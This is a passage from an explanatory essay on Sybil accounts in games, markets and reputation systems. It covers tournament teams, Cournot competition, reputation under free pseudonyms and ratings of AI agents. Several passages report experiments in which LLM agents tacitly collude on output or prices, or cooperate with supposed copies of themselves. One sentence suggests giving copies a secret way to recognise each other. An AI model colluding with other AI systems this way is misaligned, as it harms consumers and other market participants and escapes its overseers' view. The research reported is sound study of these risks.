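After the 2004 result, other researchers proposed formats meant to stop sacrifice from helping the leader. Each format runs several tournaments in a row, so that low-scoring helpers drop out and the leader loses their support. In the ecological format, high scorers get more copies in the next tournament and low scorers disappear. The other two remove one program at a time, either the one with the worst score in the latest tournament or the one with the worst total so far. All three were moderately effective without noise.

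Under noise, the ecological format hardly hurt the team, and the elimination format helped it. A team of five programs won 96% of ordinary tournaments, 94% of ecological contests, and all the contests that removed the program with the lowest total. Both formats rely on helpers finishing near the bottom, but in the noisy tournaments the four helpers ranked just behind their leader. The eliminations therefore removed rivals, and the team made up a growing share of the remaining programs.

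Removing the worst program of the latest tournament did reduce the team's wins, by two-fifths to 55%. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to luck, since a single noisy tournament decides which program leaves. When they repeated the tournaments to even out the luck, the team did better again. They call their approach robust to all three formats. That somewhat overstates the result given this drop, although the next most successful program won only 20%.

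A team can also replace the helpers it loses. In *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) placed programs on a grid, where each plays its neighbours and the most successful program in a neighbourhood takes over the square. Helpers die out quickly under these rules, so the researchers gave each leader a 70% chance of turning into a helper in every generation. Starting with a fifth of the grid, the team displaced each of six standard programs in separate simulations. Li and colleagues conclude that sacrifice makes economic sense only when the leader's win makes up for the helpers' losses. They also suggest that game theory has neglected such teams because the helpers don't fit the assumption that players are self-interested, though they do fit it if we treat their owner as the player.

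Organisers could try to identify teams and exclude them. The Southampton programs were hidden only from rival programs, since the organisers knew who had submitted them. Slany and Kienreich also hid from the organisers by entering two programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, with deliberate spelling mistakes in the e-mail. They write that nobody noticed.

Moves alone don't show whether programs are colluding, either. In a 2005 league that allowed only one program per entrant, Slany and Kienreich found two low-ranking programs that kept cooperating with the winner while it defected. These looked like helpers, but they did the same for Slany and Kienreich's own program, with which they had no arrangement. Ordinary moves had apparently triggered the behaviour by accident.

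Slany and Kienreich also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether one will serve the other in this way. This matters less in practice, because matches have a limited number of rounds and organisers can read the record, but the record doesn't show who owns the programs.

### Hired helpers

Suppose Ben owns the second account and Ann asks him to help her. If he lets her account exploit his, he gets 0 points instead of the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation, while she gets 5 instead of 3. He loses 3 points and she gains only 2, so her extra points aren't enough to compensate him. She could do so only if finishing first won her a prize worth more than the difference.

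Even with a prize, the deal can fail. Once Ann's account defects, Ben can raise his score from 0 to 1 by defecting too, which reduces hers from 5 to 1. If she pays in advance, he may take the money and defect, and if she promises to pay afterwards, he has to trust her. They can solve this with a contract, a third party who holds the money, or the prospect of future business, but each takes effort and may leave evidence.

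Slany taught about 750 computer science students a year, and he and Kienreich remark that they could in theory have enticed all of them to enter programs. A student who submits a program exactly as Slany wrote it can't back out during the tournament, so the program is as reliable as one of Slany's own. A student who can change the code before submitting it is in Ben's position.

### Programs that cannot recognise each other

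Common ownership helps little unless the accounts act on it. Suppose Ann runs two programs and tells each to earn as much as it can for itself. If they meet without recognising each other, both defect, and she gets 2 instead of 6. If she told them to cooperate with everybody, strangers would exploit them. To cooperate, programs that choose separately need either instructions that cover such meetings or some way to recognise each other.

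One possibility is to let programs read each other's source code. A simple program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, nobody can exploit it, but it doesn't cooperate with a program that works identically and is formatted differently. An owner who updates one of two accounts and forgets the other would run into this problem.

A program called FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which implies that each finds the proof it is looking for. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system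 proves only true statements about what the programs do.

FairBot doesn't help an owner much in a pseudonymous game, however, because participants seldom publish the code behind their accounts. Even if they did, Ann's FairBot would cooperate with Ben's as readily as with another of her own, so her accounts would have no advantage over those of strangers.

### Copies of one AI model

An owner can tell two copies of an AI model to maximise their combined score. Copies with different owners don't share this goal, but each might still reason that the other will probably choose as it does. If both make the same choice, they get 3 points each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting.

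*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. If one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same switch with probability b. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defection gets 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4b. This is less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation if b is above 1/2. At b = 0, the other player never follows the switch, and the concept reduces to Nash equilibrium.

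The reasoning is controversial, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends defecting even against an exact copy. The argument from common ownership doesn't depend on this dispute, because Ann prefers 6 to 5 whichever decision theory is right.

In experiments, what researchers tell a language model about the other player can greatly affect how it plays. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a repeated public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players get 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.8 to the contributor and 1.6 to the pair. Someone who owned both players would contribute everything and get 32 points a round instead of 20, but a player who cares only about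 its own score in the round should contribute nothing.

In their first study, Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. When they instructed both models to maximise their own scores, models told they were playing themselves contributed about 2 to 3 points more per round than models told they were playing another agent. When they instructed both to put collective welfare first, models told they were playing themselves contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less.

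These effects weakened in a second study, in which Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, named the opponent only once, and didn't ask for reasoning. The differences shrank to at most 1.3 points, and the extra generosity between two selfish players largely disappeared.

Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of the same model in each game. Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when the instances were told they were playing themselves. Qwen3 with selfish instructions also contributed more, Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The players were copies of one model whether or not they were told, so being copies wasn't enough to produce these differences.

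Kundu and colleagues tested nine models, most of them newer, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was, as a percentage. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and less at higher scores. As the score rose, the models argued more often in their written reasoning that similar players will choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. Models don't always write down what influences them, so *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) recommends treating such counts as a minimum.

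Many of the models also relied on meaningless similarity scores. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls, only two of five generally treated them as noise, and even these two sometimes cooperated at a score of 100%. A false claim of similarity could therefore lead a model to cooperate with a stranger who defects.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in groups of 9 to 25 agents that had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. Agents that saw labels showing each other's model family split into factions by label, although nothing in the task rewarded this. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers had shuffled them, and disappeared when there were no labels. Labels also reduced the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

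An owner who wants copies of a model to work together should give them a common goal and a secret way to recognise each other. The model's name is a poor choice for this because anyone can use it.

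## When an owner gains from accounts that compete with each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann loses points when her two accounts work against each other. In some markets, though, she can gain when they compete, because coordinated accounts hold back to avoid hurting each other's business, and rivals who expect this expand at her expense.

### Selling the same goods under two names

The standard example is a model of competition that Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell identical goods. Each decides how much to produce without knowing what the others have decided, and the price falls as total output rises. In the simplest version, each extra unit lowers the price by 1. Let β be the highest price any buyer would pay minus the cost of producing a unit. If a firm produces x and the others produce y in total, its profit is

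x(β − x − y).

For a given y, this is largest when x = (β − y)/2. If n firms all follow this rule, each produces β/(n+1) and earns β²/(n+1)².

Suppose β = 10, Ann and Ben are the only sellers, and Ann opens a second account. If Ben knows that both her accounts follow one plan, she is still a single firm and nothing changes. But if each account is run to maximize its own profit, the market has three firms.

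| Ann's accounts | Ann's total output | Ben's output | Ann's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Two, coordinated | 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Two, competing | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |

When one of Ann's accounts sells another unit, the price also falls for her other account. An owner who coordinates the accounts considers this loss, but it doesn't affect how much a competing account sells. The competing accounts therefore produce more, and Ben responds by producing less. Ann gains more from his lower output than she loses from the lower price. Buyers gain too, because total output rises from 6.67 to 7.5.

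### Mergers that lose money

Read from the bottom up, the table shows the effect of a merger. When two of three firms earning 6.25 each merge, their joint profit falls from 12.5 to 11.1. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds pointed out this consequence of Cournot's model in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983). It is surprising because the merged firm could keep producing exactly what its two parts produced before.

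*Losses from Merger* (1980), their earlier working paper, explains the loss in two steps. If Ben kept his output at 2.5, the merged firm would cut its own from 5 to 3.75 and earn 14.1. But Ben expands to 3.33 when he sees the cut, and the merged firm loses more than it had gained.

With identical firms, constant costs and a price that falls in a straight line as output rises, a merger of fewer than 80% of the firms lowers the merging firms' combined profit. So an owner with three of five accounts earns 8.3 if they compete and 6.25 if they coordinate. With four of five, the owner earns 11.1 either way, but 12.5 by running the accounts as two competing pairs. An owner with every account in the market earns the most by coordinating them. Fauli-Oller and Giralt (1995), in *Competition and Cooperation within a Multidivisional Firm*, likewise found reasons for a parent company to choose either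 cooperation or competition between its divisions.

These gains depend on rivals giving way. If firms set prices instead of quantities, a rival usually answers a price cut with its own, so an owner would rather have restrained accounts that encourage everyone to keep prices up. *Organizational design* (2010) describes the same contrast in the incentives that firms give their managers. *On the competitive effects of divisionalization* (Corchón and González-Maestre, 2000) cites an exception, a model of price competition between sellers spread around a circle, in which firms still gain by adding competing divisions without limit.

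### How many competing accounts?

If Ann has x competing accounts and other owners have y, she earns xβ²/(x+y+1)². As x grows, this changes at a rate proportional to y + 1 − x, so it is largest at

x = y + 1.

An owner's best number of accounts is one more than all the other players have together. Against ten other accounts, she should have eleven, which earn her 2.27, while one would earn 0.69. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that this is still her best reply if each account costs 0.001.

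Ben can also add accounts. If he answers Ann's two accounts with three, he earns 8.3 and she earns 5.6. She then wants four, and he wants five. Each wants one more account than the other has, and they can't both have that, so if accounts are free, there is no equilibrium with finitely many accounts. As they add accounts, the price falls towards the cost of production, and both profits fall towards zero. Corchón and González-Maestre prove that the same happens for many other demand curves, provided there are enough firms.

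A cost per account keeps Ann and Ben from adding accounts indefinitely. If each account costs 0.1, having four accounts each is an equilibrium, and so is having five each. With four, each owner keeps 4.5 after costs, compared with 11.0 if both had stayed with one. Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996) found this pattern more generally in *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*. Firms split up even though it costs them money, their profits fall, and society as a whole gains from the lower prices.

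If the only choice is between one account and two, the owners face a prisoner's dilemma. When accounts are free, each owner does better with two whatever the other does, but each earns 8 if both open a second account and 11.1 if neither does. Lambertini and Pignataro (2019), in *On the Social (Sub)Optimality of Divisionalization under Product Differentiation*, worked out when this changes. With β = 10, neither owner opens a second account if it costs more than 1.75. If it costs between 1.39 and 1.75, each owner wants a second account only if the other has one. Differences between the owners' products also weaken the incentive, because Ann's extra output then takes less business from Ben. On a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, neither owner opens a second account below about 0.66, even if it is free.

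### Sybil-commitment games

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna turn this into a general two-stage model, the Sybil-commitment game. First, each owner decides how many accounts to enter and gives each account a payoff function, the goal it will pursue. Then everyone learns the number of accounts and their goals, and the accounts play a Nash equilibrium as if each were a separate person. Owners receive what their accounts earn, minus the cost of the accounts. A game is Sybil-commitment-proof if entering one account with the owner's true goal is a dominant strategy, however many owners there are.

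In the ordinary Sybil extension, the owner chooses every account's move directly. A second account is useless in Cournot's market, because two accounts that produce 2 and 3 together earn what one account earns by producing 5, whatever the others do. The game is therefore false-name-proof, but it isn't Sybil-commitment-proof, because Ann gains from a second account once she can bind both to act separately.

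Mazorra Roig and Della Penna derive a condition that every Sybil-commitment-proof game must meet. Let u(n) be what each account earns in an equilibrium among n accounts, and suppose accounts are free. By adding a second account, an owner moves from u(n) to 2u(n+1). This must not be a gain, so u(n+1) can be at most half of u(n). If that holds for every n, n accounts together earn at most

nR/2ⁿ⁻¹,

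where R is what one account earns alone. The accounts' total payoff must therefore shrink almost by half with each additional account once there are many of them.

The theorem assumes that all players have the same bounded payoff function and that one account can earn at least as much as two by making their combined move. It also allows a small constant cost per account, of order 1/n². This allowance seems too large, because with a cost of c the argument only shows that each account's payoff is at most about c, and n accounts that earn c each can exceed the limit. The condition is safest when accounts are free.

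Cournot's market falls far short of this condition. Ten sellers would have to earn less than 0.5 in total to meet it, and they earn 8.3. A seller with no rivals gains nothing by splitting into two accounts, because it earns 25 alone and the two accounts would earn only 11.1 each. Splitting becomes profitable when it adds a third account to the market, since a seller with one rival earns 11.1 from one account and 12.5 from two.

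An owner can also gain from extra accounts in many games where players share a total in proportion to their moves. In a Tullock contest for a reward R, for example, each of n accounts keeps R/n². A second account lowers an owner's payoff from R/4 to 2R/9 if there are two owners, but raises it from R/9 to R/8 if there are three. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also simulated traders who profit from price differences between an exchange that executes orders in batches and an outside market. A trader gained by committing at least one extra account.

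### Will the owner leave the accounts alone?

Suppose Ben believes that Ann's accounts will compete, and produces 2.5. Ann can then earn 14.1 instead of 12.5 by overruling her accounts and cutting their joint output from 5 to 3.75. But if Ben expects her to do this, he produces 3.33 and she earns 11.1, the same as with one account. She needs a way to stop herself from interfering, and Ben has to know about it. If her accounts compete but Ben thinks they are coordinated and produces 3.33, she earns only 9.9, less than with one account.

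If Ben thinks Ann's two accounts are unrelated sellers, he produces 2.5 without any commitment from her, and she can secretly coordinate them and earn 14.1. This works best in a single round, because in a repeated market Ben would notice that the price is higher than it would be with three competing sellers. If he suspects from the start that one owner coordinates both accounts, he has no reason to cut his output just because a new account has appeared.

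Salant and colleagues imagined a firm that solves the problem by letting its executives decide which plants each manager runs but giving them no influence over how much the managers produce. In practice, a firm can sell a division or license its brand to franchisees who keep most of what they earn. Corchón and González-Maestre suggest that this may explain why fast-food chains split into so many outlets. However, the more control Ann gives up, the less the account belongs to her. If she sells one account to Beth for a fixed sum, Beth decides what it does and keeps the profits. Ann's commitment is then believable because she no longer has a second account.

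### Smart contracts

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna had blockchains in mind, where an owner can hand an account's decisions to a smart contract, a publicly readable program that runs automatically. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, treat such a contract as a way for a player to publicly rule out some of their later moves. They prove that having one contract is equivalent to being a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to a strategy before the others respond.

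This makes the second account unnecessary, because Ann can commit a single account to producing 5. Ben's best reply is then to produce 2.5, and she earns 12.5, the same as from two competing accounts. Polasky's *Divide and conquer* (1992) had already found that a firm that splits into rival divisions gets the same result as one that commits to a quantity first.

If Ben can use a contract too, the order matters, because the first contract can depend on the second. Ann, going first, could commit to producing 10 unless Ben's contract keeps his output close to zero. Nobody would make a profit if she produced 10, so Ben would accept a tiny profit and Ann would earn almost 25. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) calls a game side contract resilient if its equilibrium stays the same whatever the order of the contracts. Cournot's market fails this test even with one contract.

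But Ann's threat is much weaker in a pseudonymous market, because Ben can commit one account to selling almost nothing and then sell through another. A contract can guarantee that an account will sell at least a certain amount, but not that its owner will sell no more than that. Smart contracts also need a reliable digital connection to whatever they govern, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes, so they can control the sale of a digital token more easily than the output of a factory.

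### Delegating to software agents

Ann could instead give each account its own AI agent, tell each to maximise that account's profit, and keep them from communicating. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna mention such delegation as a way to commit. It separates the decisions but doesn't bind Ann, who can still change the instructions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent's mandate as revocable by the person who gave it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which delegation worked as a commitment because it kept participants from changing course during the game. Ann would need to be similarly prevented from changing the instructions, with evidence of this that Ben could see.

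The agents may also fail to compete. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), AI agents based on Gemini Pro played Cournot's game. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Two agents with β = 15 were given a goal that covered many rounds and a prompt suggesting that everyone could gain. They started at 5 units each and by the fifth round had reached 3.75 each, the quantity that maximises their joint profit.

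If Ann's agents collude only with each other, she is back at 11.1. If Ben's agent joins in and the three accounts share the monopoly profit of 25 equally, she gets 16.7 and he gets 8.3, so she would do better than under competition. But this collusion may not last in a market with more agents. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22% with two patient agents and 36% with three, but only 3% with five.

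A program simpler than a language model may compete more dependably. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found that GPT-4 agents kept output below the Nash level, but prices became competitive again when the largest firms had to play best responses. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), some learning algorithms converge to the Nash equilibrium in Cournot games under suitable conditions.

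High prices alone don't show that agents are cooperating. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied running markets, forced one agent in the copy to undercut the other, and compared the other agent's reactions. Of nine models they prompted but did not train to set prices, only one punished the price cut. Most of the high prices came from fixed rules that ignored the market. An agent with such a rule would not help Ann, because the Sybil-commitment game assumes accounts respond to one another. She could run a similar test by making one account produce an extra unit in a copy of the market. In the Cournot example, a competing account that expects this to continue should produce half a unit less.

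## Reputation and punishment when accounts are cheap

When two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma only once, each does better by defecting. If they expect to meet again, each can punish a defection by defecting in later rounds, and this threat can keep both cooperating. In a large market or forum, the same two people may never meet twice, so other people have to do the punishing, and they need to know what happened. Such places therefore keep public records of how each account has behaved.

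A reputation record is useful only if the punishment reaches the account's owner. When Ann cheats Ben, she keeps the gain, but the bad rating goes to her account. If she can drop that account and return under a new name for free, punishing the old account does not hurt her, however long it continues.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a case from the early internet in which a woman invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved on to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS. In another case, a girl of about 15 deceived some 400 parents of premature babies for months. The group then asked members for information showing that they really had premature babies, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some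 honest newcomers.

### A game with free name changes

In Friedman and Resnick's model, M players are active in each period and are paired at random for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Whatever the partner does, defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff and takes 2 from the partner's, so every defection lowers their combined payoff by 1.

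At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Players don't know in advance when they will leave, and they stay for 1/α periods on average. Everybody can see what each account has done and which accounts it has met. But players can take a new name at any time for free, and then look exactly like new arrivals. The measure of success is the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everybody always cooperates and 0 if everybody always defects.

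The simplest rule is to punish the offender. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous period, and defect against anyone who broke it. With fixed names, this works whenever α is at most 1/2. If players stay ten periods on average, for example, α = 0.1. A player who defects gains 1 now, but with probability 0.9 she is still there in the next period, when her partner's defection lowers her payoff by 2. Her expected loss of 1.8 is larger than her gain. The rule also works when players make occasional mistakes. If every player does the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time, the average payoff is still about 0.98.

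When names are free, the same rule fails. A player can defect, take a new name, meet a partner who cooperates with newcomers, and defect again, getting 2 in every period instead of 1.

Punishing everybody solves this problem. Under a grim trigger, all players cooperate until somebody defects, and then all of them defect forever. A defector can't escape punishment by taking a new name, because everyone defects against every name. With α = 0.1, a defector gains 1 once, then loses 1 in each of the nine further periods she can expect to play. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even when names are free.

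But a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, about ten will do so in an average period, and the chance of a period without any mistakes is about 1 in 23,000. A single malicious player could also end cooperation on purpose. Limiting the punishment to a few periods helps only if mistakes are very rare. In a large population, somebody makes one in almost every period, so the punishment would keep restarting and nobody would have a reason to cooperate.

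### Making newcomers pay their dues

The rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" still works when players make mistakes, but it is harsher on newcomers. Veterans in good standing cooperate with one another, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. A public random draw decides in which periods veterans may defect. A player who breaks the rule loses good standing and does best to start again as a newcomer.

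How often must veterans collect? A player who defects against the rule gains 1. If she is still active in the next period, which has probability 1 − α, she is a newcomer again. In a period of dues, she loses 2 if she meets a veteran, because she gets −1 instead of 1. She loses 1 if she meets another newcomer, because as a veteran she could have collected dues herself. Leaving mistakes aside, a large population has a fraction α of newcomers, so the average loss in such a period is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. If q is the share of periods with dues, the rule deters defection when

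q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

For α = 0.1, veterans have to collect dues in at least 58% of periods. Newcomers can't profit by refusing. A newcomer who answers a veteran's defection with her own gets 0 instead of −1, but she must then start over and face the dues again.

With the same numbers and the lowest q that works, a newcomer expects to lose 2/(2 − α) in her first period, compared with full cooperation. On average, she recovers half of this later by collecting from other newcomers. Nobody gets the other half, because each collection takes 2 from one player and gives only 1 to another.

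| Average stay | Periods with dues | Newcomer's expected loss in the first period | Average amount won back later | Share of total payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 69% | 1.11 | 0.56 | 11% |
| 10 periods | 58% | 1.05 | 0.53 | 5.3% |
| 100 periods | 51% | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.5% |

Distrust of newcomers therefore does little harm where people stay for years and a lot where they come and go. It is also unfair in a way the averages don't show, because somebody who leaves after one period bears the distrust and gets nothing in return.

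Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage in several ways. eBay sellers often waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but shipped to veterans at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic by post, the trader without a reputation had to send first and hope the other would reciprocate.

### Why no rule does much better

Punishing innocent newcomers looks wasteful, so it is natural to look for something cleverer. Friedman and Resnick prove that there isn't much to find. If fewer than 30% of players leave per period, mistakes are rare but never disappear, and the population is large enough for many mistakes to happen in every period, no equilibrium of the game with free names gives an average payoff noticeably above

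1 − α/(2 − α),

which is what paying dues achieves. For α = 0.1, that is about 0.947.

The proof rests on two observations. First, veterans must on average have better prospects than newcomers, or players would defect and come back under a new name. Creating this gap requires defections, each of which lowers the total payoff by 1. Second, the gap can be created with the smallest loss when veterans defect against newcomers, because each defection makes the newcomer worse off and the veteran better off. When two newcomers start with low stakes and build up trust slowly, neither gives anything to a veteran, so creating the same gap lowers the total payoff more.

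Imposing dues on newcomers only after a period in which somebody defected helps in a small group but does little in a large one. Twenty players who each defect by mistake once in a thousand periods get through 98% of periods without a mistake, and could waive the dues after each of those periods. In a large population, somebody defects by mistake in almost every period, so one more defection hardly changes how newcomers are treated in the next. The rule would therefore hardly deter a player who plans to defect and return as a newcomer.

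The theorem depends on the order in which these quantities become extreme. If mistakes become ever rarer while the population stays the same, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by punishing everybody for a limited time after a defection. For a site with many thousands of users, it is more realistic to assume that mistakes will keep happening at a steady rate.

Other assumptions are more doubtful. The model makes departures unpredictable because players who know they are about to leave have no reason to protect their reputations. In a model by Tadelis that Friedman and Resnick cite, owners who can sell their name when they leave still have a reason to protect its reputation. The model also assumes that the public record is complete and true, but eBay users hesitated to leave negative comments for fear of getting one back.

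### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick offer two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. The first is to charge an entry fee for every new account. The fee makes an account too expensive to throw away, whereas in one-shot games it limits how many accounts an owner runs at once. With α = 0.1, a defector gains 1 and has to pay the fee F again with probability 0.9, so a fee of 1.11 is enough. Everyone can then cooperate with newcomers. The fee only transfers money, while a deliberately slow registration procedure wastes everybody's time.

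An entry fee works well only if players are alike. Suppose a unit of money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee then has to be about 111 to deter the rich, but a poor player wouldn't join at that price because her whole stay is worth only 10. If the fee is 10 or less, she would pay it, but it costs a rich player the equivalent of at most 0.1, so he can defect in every period and buy a new name each time. Treating newcomers badly instead of charging them has the same weakness if some players get much more out of the game than others.

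The operator could return the fees by dividing them among the players of the previous period. A player who stays for an average time would get her money back, but people who planned a short visit would subsidise the rest, and some would stay on only to collect.

The second remedy is a name that its owner can't replace. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them at most one special identifier per arena, such as a group of support forums. People can still open ordinary accounts, but players defect against those, so nobody has a reason to use one. Punishing offenders then works as it does with fixed names. Newcomers with the special identifier can expect good treatment from the first day, and rich and poor take part on the same terms.

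The intermediary does not need to learn which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, with an envelope. Ann writes her new name on a sheet of paper, puts it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not had an identifier for this arena before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet, which Ann takes out and shows to other players. She should wait a while before using the name, because an intermediary who sees a new name appear minutes after her request can guess that it is hers.

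This remedy has drawbacks too. Ann needs a verified identity first. She can still get a second identifier by borrowing someone else's identity, a problem that modern proof-of-personhood schemes share. Competing intermediaries would have to exchange customer lists, so one of them has to have a monopoly. Someone who loses the key to her identifier can't simply ask for another.

If one arena covers all of a company's auctions, a cheat can't start afresh in another of them, but a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same name. A narrower arena protects her privacy but gives a cheat more places to start afresh.

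### Accounts that vouch for each other

Whitewashing only gets rid of a bad record, but an owner with several accounts at once can also create a good one by having fake accounts leave feedback. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call this phantom feedback and treat it as a separate threat from whitewashing. Entry fees make phantom feedback more expensive but don't rule it out. Where accounts are free, the defence has to come from how the system turns feedback into scores.

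A reputation function takes a network of accounts, with numbers on the links that show how much each account trusts another, and gives every account a score. It treats all accounts alike if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and their numbers. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that such a function can't resist Sybil accounts unless it is useless, like one that gives every account the same score.

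If a reputation function depends only on the pattern of links between accounts, someone can get a top score by copying the network. Suppose a market has 100 accounts and Ann's has the worst score. She opens 100 more and reproduces every link in the market among them. One of her new accounts now has the same links as the best-rated account, so the function must give both the same score, and no account outranks hers. Ann needs to know the network, but she doesn't have to do anything useful for anyone.

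Some functions that measure trust from a fixed starting point do resist Sybil attacks. A real account differs from its fake twin under these functions because only the real account has links that lead back to the starting point. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls fully personalised reputations, which depend on who is asking, a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system.

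In the following network, Ben is the starting point. Each number is the amount of satisfactory work that the account at the arrow's tip has done for the account at its tail. Ann has done 3 units for Beth and 2 for Ben. She owns two more accounts, which report enormous amounts of work for each other and for her.

```
Ben ──8──> Beth ──3──> Ann <──1000──> Ann2 <──1000──> Ann3
 │                      ^
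 └──────────2───────────┘
```

If an account's score is the sum of the numbers on the arrows pointing to it, Beth has 8, and Ann's second account raises Ann's score from 5 to 1,005. Suppose the score is instead the maximum flow from Ben, which is the largest amount that could travel from him to the account if no link carried more than its number. Beth still has 8, and Ann has 5, of which 3 comes through Beth and 2 directly. Ann2 and Ann3 also have 5, because everything that reaches them has to cross the same two links. Ann can add accounts and raise the numbers between them, but none of her accounts will get above 5 unless someone outside the group trusts her more.

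Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, object that this protects only against a single account with an inflated score. If Ann opens 100 accounts behind the same two links, each scores 5, for a total of 500. If Ben is willing to do as much work for each account as its score, Ann can ask him for 500 units of work after doing only 5. Stannat and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the owner's accounts and compare the total with what the owner's honest work would have earned. Maximum flow fails by this standard because the ratio of total score to honest earnings grows without limit as Ann adds accounts.

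Limiting the total score isn't enough either. Personalised PageRank scores each account by how often a random walker visits it. The walker follows links at random from a starting point and now and then returns there. The scores can't add up to more than 1, however many accounts there are. But an attacker who connects two accounts by very strong links in both directions can trap the walker between them, and so get far more work from others than the attacker has done.

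A better solution is to let trust run out. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) does this for payments between AI agents. A payment can go ahead only if the paths from the buyer to the seller have enough unused trust, and that trust is reserved until the buyer reports on the result. After a good or neutral report the trust is available again, and after a bad one it is gone. In the example, if Ben pays 5 to Ann3, he uses up both links, and nobody can pay any of Ann's accounts until he reports. Ben and Beth together never have more than 5 at risk, whether Ann has three accounts or 10,000, the largest number simulated in the paper.

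Hostile buyers can exploit the same reservations by falsely reporting bad results to destroy trust between honest accounts. The protocol therefore lets an outsider's payments travel through honest accounts only to the extent that the outsider has already bought from honest sellers and reported satisfaction. If a path can have at most H links, each unit spent this way can destroy at most H − 1 units of trust between honest accounts, or three units when the limit is four links.

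AgentValve limits losses but can't prevent them. Ann can serve Ben honestly until he trusts her with 100 and then cheat him out of it. AgentValve also depends on a set of accounts that are honest from the start, and a new seller has to pay a fee to get a first link from one of them. Ben sees a score of zero for both an honest newcomer and a new Sybil account, so here too, honest newcomers have to pay to get started.

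### Ratings of AI agents under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, where anyone can rate them. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May, when there were about 173,000 registered agents. Zhang and colleagues put the number at more than 550,000 by October.

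The registry rejects ratings from an agent's registered owner or operator, but the rule applies to accounts, so an owner can still rate the agent from a new account. The standard doesn't require the reviewer to have used the agent. On each of the three chains, at least 98.7% of ratings included no reference to a payment or task.

The registry can also calculate an agent's average rating, which gives every rating the same weight. The standard's designers expected users to choose which reviewers to count, which would amount to a fixed starting point, but the services meant to help with that choice don't exist yet. For the median agent, a single rating of 100 is enough to lift the average above 90. Submitting that rating costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but because the registry accepts almost any number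 as a rating, one entry of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

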